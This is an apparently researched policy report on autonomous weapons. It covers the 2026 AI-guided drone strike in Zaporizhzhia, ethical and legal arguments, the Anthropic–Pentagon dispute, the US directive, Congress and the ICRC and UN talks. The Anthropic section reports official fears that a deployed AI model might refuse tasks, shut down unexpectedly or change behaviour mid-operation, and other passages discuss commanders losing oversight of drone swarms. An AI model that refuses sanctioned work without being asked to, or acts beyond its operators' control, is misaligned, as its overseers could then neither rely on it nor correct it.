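There is more physical evidence for a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reported it in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, relying on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. According to these sources, Russian operators programmed a small Molniya drone to fly to a particular gas station and, once close, to pick its exact target from the types of object it had been trained to recognise, most likely the station's propane tanks.

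The drone never reached them because it failed to clear a building, hit a wall and exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

The evidence that the drone was autonomous comes in several pieces of unequal strength:

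- The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting radio signals. This makes a live pilot unlikely. But a drone that simply flies to set coordinates doesn't need an antenna either.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed that photographs taken by the newspaper showed this model. Such a computer can run software that selects targets, but it can also be used just for navigation, and Ukraine has found the same model in a Russian cruise missile.
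- The minicomputer was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said it held images of the terrain, which would help the drone stay on course, and code showing which types of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

The code is the most important evidence because only it bears directly on how the drone selected a target. It is also the evidence for which readers depend most on Ukrainian officials. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians doesn't appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who also co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The account is detailed and consistent, but it comes from one side in a war, and other investigators have not been able to examine the code.

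If this account is right, the deaths were probably due to a failure of steering rather than recognition, since the drone hit a wall on its way to the propane tanks and did not mistake a student for one. A human pilot might also have hit the wall. Better recognition would have made no difference, and a drone that steered better might have set off the propane and killed more people. The operators had chosen a civilian gas station as the target, so even a perfect machine would have been carrying out a harmful task.

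The drones were cheap and were lost whether or not they worked, so the operators could tolerate a very high error rate and still learn something from each flight. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing these drones since May over the city of Zaporizhzhia, whose residents had no say in it.

Investigators were also able to learn this much partly by luck, because some of the drones failed to explode and their developers hadn't encrypted the computers. Encryption is easy to add, so a future strike may leave much less to examine.

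### The systems compared

None of these weapons can reverse a strike, so irreversibility can't explain why some had better results than others. Their surroundings seem to matter more than how narrowly their targets are defined. Patriot's targets in 2003 were nearly as narrowly defined as those of Phalanx, and propane tanks are a narrower category than rockets. The systems with the better records defend a limited space in which little else resembles the target, and their crews know a lot about what is nearby. Harpy and the drone in Zaporizhzhia searched for targets in places their crews could not watch.

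Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, particularly since armies publicise their successes and only some failures become public. The cases are more useful for testing claims that a weapon must be safe because its job is narrow or because somebody supervises it.

| System | Target | Operating domain | Last human decision before the strike | Who a wrong strike could kill | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
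| Phalanx, automatic mode | Fast objects closing on a ship | Sea around the ship | Switching on automatic fire | Crews of nearby ships and aircraft | In service since 1980; hit a friendly ship in 1991 |
| Iron Dome | Rockets on predictable paths | Airspace that Israel monitors closely | Normally, authorising the launch | Aircrews; people under falling debris | Thousands of interceptions; disputed success rate |
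| Harpy | Radar signals of known types | A distant area, for up to several hours | Launching it into the area | Anyone near the radar | Little public evidence |
| Patriot in 2003 | Ballistic and anti-radiation missiles | Airspace full of friendly aircraft | Firing (Tornado); making launchers ready (F/A-18, in Hawley's account) | Aircrews | Nine missiles engaged; two friendly aircraft shot down, three dead |
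| Last-mile guidance in Ukraine | One object that a pilot has selected | The final stretch of a flight | Selecting the target | Anyone near the target | Used at scale; no reliable public hit rates |
| Drones near Bakhmut | Everything in an area, by their maker's account | Part of the front line | Launching them into the area | Anyone in the area | Two soldiers reportedly killed; not officially confirmed |
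| Drone in Zaporizhzhia | Trained object types, probably propane tanks | A city | Choosing the gas station | Anyone nearby | Hit a wall; three civilians dead; autonomy rests on Ukrainian evidence |

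## Does a narrow purpose make an autonomous weapon acceptable?

A small drone built to find tanks in a battle area and crash into them has several of the properties that make office work suitable for an agent. It does one job, so its designers can train it on pictures of tanks and concentrate their tests on that job. The army expects to lose the drone, so a flight that hits nothing costs only the price of the drone. A hit is easy to recognise, at least if another drone is filming.

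Jamming adds a practical reason for autonomy. Most drones need a constant link to an operator, and CSIS points out that without one they tend to drift off course or fall out of the sky. A drone that can finish the job alone still works when its link is jammed, and its operators can stay farther from the fighting. A lost drone also has no crew to rescue. When the US lost an F-15E over Iran in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people.

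In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots might eventually behave more ethically than soldiers in some narrow situations. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, and it doesn't take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any attack that would break rules drawn from the laws of war. He didn't claim that robots could already behave better than soldiers, and he supported a moratorium until they could.

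Drone pilots work far from danger, but *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes how fatigue, distress and too much information still slow their reactions and lead to errors. Machines don't have these problems, but they also don't feel pity, and will carry out an order to attack civilians that some soldiers would refuse.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later helped revise the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argued in a 2016 essay that the ethical problems depend on what is autonomous. He distinguished munitions, the vehicles that carry them, and software that plans whole operations. It is easier to hold a person responsible for a munition because somebody has to launch it. His defence therefore applies much better to the tank drone than to a machine that runs a battle.

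Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the original Pentagon policy, is more cautious. In *Army of None* (2018), he accepts some autonomous weapons and doubts that a complete ban would work, but wants people to stay involved in decisions to kill. He recalls a girl of five or six in Afghanistan who walked around his sniper team with some goats and was apparently reporting its position to the Taliban. In his reading, the laws of war would have allowed the team to shoot her because she was taking part in the fighting. Nobody on the team suggested it, but a machine that followed the law perfectly might have fired.

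### What a lawful attack requires

The drone succeeds if it hits a tank. The people who launch it must also follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, set out in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Most countries have joined the protocol, and the US, which has not, accepts versions of all three rules.

**Distinction** means attacking only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A working enemy tank nearly always qualifies. A fuel tank qualifies if an army fills its trucks there, but not if it serves only commuters, and the two look the same from above. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was probably searching for propane tanks,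 and even perfect recognition would not have shown whether they were lawful targets.

People are even harder to identify as lawful targets. A soldier who surrenders, or who is too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target but still wears the same uniform. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Software that identifies targets by their uniforms and rifles would get many of these cases wrong.

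**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. An attack on a tank in an empty field easily meets this test. If a full bus stops beside the tank, whether the attack is allowed depends partly on what the tank is doing. Destroying a tank that is about to break through a defensive line offers a much larger advantage than destroying one that has been stuck in the mud for a week. A camera can help count the people nearby, but the military advantage depends on the commander's plan, and there is no agreed way to weigh that advantage against civilian lives.

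A designer can avoid part of this problem by making the machine stricter than the law. For example, the drone could abort its attack whenever it detects a person outside the tank and within 50 metres of it. The drone would then pass up many lawful attacks, but an army could test whether it follows this rule, whereas it can't easily test whether a drone correctly judges harm to be "excessive". The rule still wouldn't protect people inside a building that the drone's camera can't see into.

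**Precautions** are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. These include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce harm to civilians, and warning them if circumstances permit. The attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A commander can do most of this before launch. But if jamming has cut the link when the bus arrives, only the drone can call off the attack.

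Many military lawyers reply that these duties fall on people, so a weapon doesn't need to understand proportionality as long as its commander can judge it well enough in advance. This seems right, but it means the length of the flight matters. A judgment that a field is empty is probably still good two minutes after launch but may be of little use after six hours.

### Outside the test conditions

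The drone's low price gives an army a reason to use it but does not justify wrong strikes, which nobody can undo, to the people below. The share of its strikes that are wrong depends heavily on where it flies, even if the software and the definition of the target stay the same. Suppose it attacks 99% of the tanks it sees and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. If an army sends enough of these drones to an area with ten tanks and ten civilian vehicles, it can expect them to attack 9.9 tanks and 0.1 civilian vehicles, so about 1% of the strikes are wrong. On a road with ten tanks and 990 civilian vehicles, it can expect them to attack 9.9 of each, so half the strikes are wrong.

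An enemy will also try to create conditions that the designers didn't test. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes US Marines who spent several days walking around a robot so that engineers could teach it to detect people. The Marines then tried to reach it unnoticed, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot only missed people. An enemy could cause a worse error by getting an autonomous weapon to attack the wrong thing, for instance by parking tanks among trucks that look like them.

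Users can keep a weapon away from situations that confuse it only if they know which ones do. Wood and Rebera argue that the users of an opaque recognition system, whose workings they can't inspect, may not know what kinds of mistake it could make. If such a system flags an unarmed man as a threat, a person reviewing the video can correct the mistake. But if the system controls a weapon, it may kill him before anyone discovers that this kind of error is possible.

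More training data may help, but the amount is a poor guide to how reliable a weapon will be. The maker of Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, says that software trained on more than 800,000 images lets the missile lock onto stationary targets by itself in an emergency. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Stop Saying "AI"* that 800,000 frames of film would last about nine hours, and question whether that is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, since 800,000 carefully chosen stills can show far more variety than nine hours of film. It would be more useful to know how many of the images show decoys, burnt-out tanks and civilian vehicles.

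### Empty places and fallible people

Defenders can answer much of this by limiting the weapon to military objects in places without civilians, for a short time. In the example, moving the drones from the busy road to the quieter area cut the share of wrong strikes from half to 1% with the same software. The Red Cross has proposed similar limits. Wood and colleagues argue that once people have set tight limits on what a weapon can attack and where, the remaining worries are mostly about its reliability.

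In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, argues that whether an autonomous weapon is acceptable depends on where it is used. He thinks such weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse them. He rejects them for close combat on the ground, where a person at a window may be hanging out washing or about to shoot. His example of structured airspace calls for some caution, because in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in airspace full of coalition flights.

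Confining an autonomous weapon to one area also protects civilians only while they stay out of it. Civilians return to fields and roads when the shooting stops, and an army that wants to take a city has to fight where people live.

Another reply is to compare machines with real soldiers rather than perfect ones. Ramos's own experience supports it. In Afghanistan in 2009, his patrol had been fighting for twenty hours when intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he still wants a person to make the decision.

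People also make grave errors when they have much more time. In August 2021, a US drone crew and its commanders watched a car in Kabul for hours before a strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military first defended the strike and later admitted it was a mistake. If a machine made fewer errors of this kind in the same situations, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

This is the best argument for autonomous weapons, but nobody can yet show that it is true of any weapon that searches for targets on land. Armies publish very little about how often their machines hit the wrong target, and not much more about how often their soldiers do. A fair comparison would also need machines and soldiers to face the same targets in the same surroundings, with an enemy trying to deceive both.

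A lower error rate could still lead to more deaths, because cheap weapons make more attacks possible. Suppose an army with human pilots carries out 1,000 strikes a year and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 50 wrong strikes. If autonomous drones let it carry out 10,000 strikes and get only 2% wrong, that is 200 wrong strikes. Some of the extra strikes may shorten the war or save the army's own soldiers, but anyone defending the drones would have to argue for those benefits and not rely on the error rate alone.

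### Who answers for a death

Some people would object even to a weapon that passed all these tests. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon, and rejected all three. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong target, and they can't predict all the choices of a system that learns. The commander gave the order, but the more autonomous the machine is, the less the order determines what it does. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that this problem, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, would make using such weapons unethical.

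His argument was about machines that make much more complex choices, and it is weakest for a narrow munition. A commander who sends an anti-tank drone to a particular field for ten minutes knows roughly what it will do, much as an artillery officer knows roughly where shells will land. If the field was full of refugees and the commander didn't check, it seems fair to blame the commander.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap even for more complex machines. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that armies already divide responsibility between those who give orders and those who carry them out, and could divide it between developers and commanders in the same way. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that people are either indirectly responsible for what a machine does or blameless, as in a true accident. They think the real problem is a lack of control. Wood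 and Rebera say that machines only "execute processes" and don't make decisions.

These replies show that an army could assign responsibility, but not that it will. After both Patriot shootdowns, investigators could name the people who had designed the rules, trained the crews and given the orders, and nobody was disciplined. Autonomy may make such outcomes more common. Zampaglione and colleagues warn of a "moral buffer", in which a machine's involvement makes people feel less answerable for what it does. A law could reduce the problem by requiring the army to name a responsible commander before each launch, but that would be a change to the institution, which narrowing the weapon's task doesn't bring about.

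Christof Heyns, the UN's former expert on unlawful killings, argued from human dignity that a person should not die because of a calculation by a machine that can't understand what a life is worth. On this view, the attack wrongs its victim because nobody considered whether to spare them. This holds even if the attack is lawful, accurate and aimed at an enemy soldier, and even if someone can be held responsible for it.

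Critics answer that most victims of war have never received this kind of consideration. A gunner who shells a trench ten kilometres away doesn't think about each soldier in it, and a soldier who kills out of hatred hardly respects his victim's dignity. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, warned in 2019 against relying on dignity alone, because people understand it in so many ways.

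The objection is most persuasive for weapons designed to recognise and kill people. A weapon that targets only radars or tanks doesn't select people, although it may kill the crew, so limiting autonomous weapons to such targets would partly answer the objection. Neither that limit nor better test results would satisfy people who think any death by machine is degrading.

### Software that directs many weapons

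A munition can have a narrow purpose while the system that chooses its targets does not. CSIS gives the example of an Army surveillance drone that finds a target and passes it to a closer Navy loitering munition. Software that connects thousands of such drones has to combine reports from many sensors, keep aircraft from colliding and decide which weapon to send where. Because the munition only goes where the software sends it, testing the munition on pictures of tanks would show very little about whether the whole system attacks the right targets.

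Armies already use software that does part of this work. Ukraine's Delta system combines information from drones, satellites, microphones and civilians' messages. In March 2026, the Pentagon made Maven Smart System, which handles targeting and intelligence, a permanent programme. People still decide on the attacks, but CSIS expects that such software will soon select and engage targets without an operator's involvement.

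This would remove several of the protections that come with a single-purpose weapon. A tank drone that makes a mistake destroys one thing, but if the software mislabels a type of farm vehicle as a rocket launcher, it can send a hundred accurate weapons at a hundred farmers. Scharre has proposed judging an autonomous weapon's risk by the damage it could do before a person regains control. By that measure, a drone with one warhead is much less risky than the software that directs a thousand drones.

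People may also find the software harder to supervise. Wood and colleagues expect commanders to struggle as they direct more machines, and to come under pressure to give up their role because they slow the fighting down. They also think people may be unable to follow a swarm's "reasoning", which would make the swarm hard to oversee during an attack or correct afterwards. These are partly predictions, since little is public about the most advanced systems. But reports about Lavender suggest that even software that only recommends targets can lead people to hand over the judgment.

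CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select and engage targets by itself, so that the Pentagon's reviews cover it. CSIS also wants the US to build such systems faster, so this isn't a call for restraint. The wider definition makes sense, because otherwise an army could review every munition and never examine the program that picks the targets. But CSIS goes too far in proposing to include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would cover a program that decides which unit gets ammunition first, and reviewing it as a weapon would leave less time for the software that chooses targets.

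CSIS also argues that the military should own this software, partly to protect it from decisions by a company's chief executive. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with an AI company over a similar question.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

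Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026). He supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, and offered to help make the models more reliable. He therefore objected to using current models without a person or proper safeguards, and better models could in principle remove that objection. The statement gives no error rates, so outsiders can't judge how far the models fell short.

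The Pentagon's argument was mainly about control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Pentagon official Emil Michael warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He later said that Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits. The Pentagon has also said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the disagreement was more about who sets the limits than about any planned weapon.

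The two sides were closer on who should make military decisions than their language suggested. Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes them, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. But in early March 2026, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which barred its products from sensitive military systems. Anthropic challenged both designations.

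In August, the district court in California ruled for the company on one of them. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the designation didn't meet the law's definition, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The company also can't see what the military asks Claude or enforce its limits by technical means. There is therefore less reason to fear a sudden shutdown, but Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was only a promise in a contract, and the company had little way to check whether the military kept it.

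In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use, and the majority held that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic may be unable to reach a deployed model, but it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms.

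Both sides relied on the fact that nobody can fully predict what these models will do. At a hearing in May, one judge in the majority called Claude "a fundamental black box" and the other said it was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon feared that an unpredictable model might refuse to act, and Anthropic feared that it might attack the wrong people. Both fears are reasonable, and the Pentagon's tests of each new version might miss either problem if it appeared only in rare situations. An army can keep a backup in case a model refuses to act, but it can't reverse a strike once the model has carried it out.

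Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, since it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation stays in force until the court acts.

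## What limits do military rules and treaty talks set?

Anthropic's contract could restrict only the use of Anthropic's models. The Pentagon's limits on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it introduced in 2012 and last revised in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't prohibit the US from developing or using such weapons, contrary to some news reports. It sets conditions for them, and how closely senior officials examine a weapon depends largely on the task they expect it to do.

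### Human judgment without human control

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use of force. The Congressional Research Service describes this standard as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Judgment here doesn't mean control, so a commander who studies a field, decides that an attack there would be lawful and launches a drone has exercised judgment even if the drone then picks its own target.

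"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. In 2018, the US government explained that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Some flexibility makes sense because a ship's crew with ten seconds to react can't deliberate like a crew planning an attack for the next day. But such a flexible standard is hard to break. Two officers could disagree about whether a six-hour search for targets leaves enough room for human judgment, and they couldn't settle the disagreement by consulting the directive.

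A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. A drone sent to spend ten minutes looking for tanks in a field can't move on to the nearest road without asking an operator if it finds none. The military also has to test weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.

The directive allows for some wrong strikes. Its stated aim is to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, but it doesn't specify an error rate. The Pentagon's head of research and engineering oversees how minimum reliability thresholds are set.

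### Which weapons skip the senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, the three officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals when the military need is urgent.

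Four groups of weapons don't need this review:

| Exempt weapons | Wording in the directive | What the exemption relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | "without any modes of operation in which they are intended to function" autonomously | A person selects the target |
| Supervised defences of bases and crewed vehicles | "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" | Defence, equipment as the target, time pressure, a supervisor |
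| Supervised defences of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | "defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels" | Defence, equipment as the target, a supervisor |
| Weapons that neither kill nor destroy, such as jammers | "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets" | Equipment as the target, limited harm |

"Materiel" means equipment rather than people, and a saturation attack is one with too many missiles or drones for defenders to handle one by one. The exemptions don't depend on how cheap a weapon is or how narrowly its target is defined. The tank drone would therefore need a senior review even though it is expendable and looks for only one kind of object. Harpy, which hunts for radars without human supervision, would need one too. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, but the directive doesn't ban such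 a weapon.

Phalanx fits the exemption for defending crewed vehicles. In 2003, Patriot would probably have fit the exemption for defending bases, because crews supervised it and its intended targets were missiles. But Patriot killed three friendly airmen because it was operating in a sky full of aircraft, and the conditions for an exemption don't include how crowded the surroundings are. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review, where someone might catch the problem.

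Time pressure is a reason to use a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine will make good decisions, and it weakens the supervision that the exemption relies on. The exemption for protecting uncrewed vessels is harder to justify, because it doesn't require time pressure and the vessels have no crew to protect.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends heavily on what the military intends, so it could cover a drone like the Altius, which can reportedly do more on its own than its users allow. Just Security describes a difficult case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks individually. If they may, the operator has selected little more than a description of the targets, and software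 decides which tanks match it as members of the original formation.

The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons. Software that assigns targets to weapons could therefore go unreviewed if the Pentagon doesn't classify it as part of a weapon.

### The overdue rewrite

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. It required Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but nobody seems to have reported a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest one known to the public. The Pentagon has to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, so they may know of changes that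 haven't been published.

The memorandum's stated aims are to keep up with AI's capabilities and to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Either stricter or looser rules could serve those aims. Hegseth's January AI strategy points towards looser rules, since it directs the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

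Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, isn't especially worried. He says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to prioritise reliable weapons, and that Congress could help by writing into law that people have the central role in decisions to use force. He is probably right that soldiers don't want weapons that might turn on them. But this protects civilians less well, because an army can be satisfied with a drone that never hits its own troops but occasionally hits civilians.

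The directive does not require an operator in the loop, and its senior review exists largely to decide whether to approve weapons that work without one. But a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive, an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

### Congress and the new command

Congress could make some of these rules harder to change. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would write the review process and the standard of human judgment into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft largely supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. But it would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and would ban using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

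Two of the committee's other proposals would help people learn from errors. One would require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the other would require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. Such records could have helped investigators after the US struck a girls' school early in the war with Iran. The US had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The committee also proposes giving the Pentagon's testing office a larger role, although the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

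The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy, which would have to include procedures for identifying the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. This would partly address the worry that nobody is accountable for a machine's mistake.

Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft doesn't directly mention the waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. Last year's defence bill required the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and the waiver's expected length. Basumallik and colleagues suggest also requiring notice when a waiver lasts longer than expected, because a temporary exception could otherwise continue for years without Congress noticing. Congress was still working on the 2027 bill in early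 December.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is creating an organisation to get more of these weapons into use. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress doesn't give it, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

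The command's mission includes building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the US does. That goal justifies accepting the loss of many drones but not wrong strikes, so protecting civilians will still depend on the directive, the laws of war and whatever Congress adds.

### The Red Cross's limits

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning two kinds of autonomous weapons, those that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. It would allow the rest, but with limits on what they attack, where, for how long, in what situations and on what scale.

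| ICRC proposal | What it would mean for a drone | Nearest rule in the US directive |
|---|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable weapons | No drone whose users can't foresee what it will attack | Realistic testing, with no published error limit |
| Ban weapons that target people | No drone that searches for soldiers | No ban, but a senior review |
| Limit the types of target | Tanks, but not ordinary trucks | Equipment only, for exempt autonomous weapons |
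| Limit the area and duration | One field for ten minutes | Limits that match the commander's intentions |
| Limit the situations | Only where there are no civilians, for example | Senior review of risks to non-targets |
| Limit the scale | A maximum number of attacks per launch, for example | No specific limit |

The limits on area and duration keep a commander's judgment from going out of date while the drone is in the air. A limit on scale, such as five strikes per launch, would contain the damage if the software mistook farm vehicles for rocket launchers.

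In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposed allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature wherever it is, but a gas station isn't, even when an army's use of it makes it a lawful target. The machine would therefore not have to judge whether a civilian object's use has made it a lawful target, which is one of the hardest legal judgments. The rule would have prohibited using the Russian drone that was apparently searching for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, even if it had recognised every propane tank correctly.

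The ban on targeting people similarly means software doesn't have to recognise surrender or tell a fighter from a civilian with a rifle. It would also rule out attacks like the one Alexander Kokhanovskyy described near Bakhmut. The ban restricts only what a weapon searches for, so crews could still die inside the tanks.

The US government has argued that automatic targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. The ICRC replies that recent high-tech wars have brought widespread devastation, not better outcomes for civilians. Neither argument is conclusive. A weapon can be accurate in a war that is devastating for other reasons, and no army has published the error rates needed to compare its autonomous weapons with its soldiers.

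### What the UN experts agreed

The ICRC wants states to adopt its limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member countries. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of a group of government experts told a preparatory meeting that the group had spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement and had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

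In the report's working definition, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, a lethal autonomous weapon is one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and no intervention from its operator. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft by the same group, did not mention loss of life in its main definition and specified that a weapon could qualify even when used only to damage objects.

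Adding loss of life narrows the definition less than it might seem to. Before the group adopted the wording, its chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose or primary function, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on purpose. An army therefore couldn't avoid the definition by declaring that a drone able to kill people is only for use against tanks.

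The US exemptions, by contrast, depend on intended use. If Anduril's Altius drone can do everything its maker has advertised, it could count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the UN definition even while the US fields it as semi-autonomous. The two texts are closer on groups of targets. The chair explained that people can select a particular formation, but that a weapon is still autonomous if they give it a category and it selects which members to attack.

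Lundgren and Wood consider the UN definition far too broad because it includes many weapons designed only to attack equipment. This would be a serious problem if the agreement banned every weapon it defined, but less so if it banned some and regulated others, as the ICRC proposes. The ICRC (2026) called the definition in the July draft workable and urged states not to narrow it.

According to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, the final text includes some prohibitions and a duty to review the legality of weapons, but campaigners objected that it does not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people. The ICRC's proposals on such weapons go much further.

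States also disagree about what they accepted. The text affirms the need for human control, but Turkey put on record that this creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control of a weapon. Turkey also said that the word "must" in the text only reflects duties each state already has. Under this reading, a country could accept the text without changing anything it does.

### Geneva, November 2026

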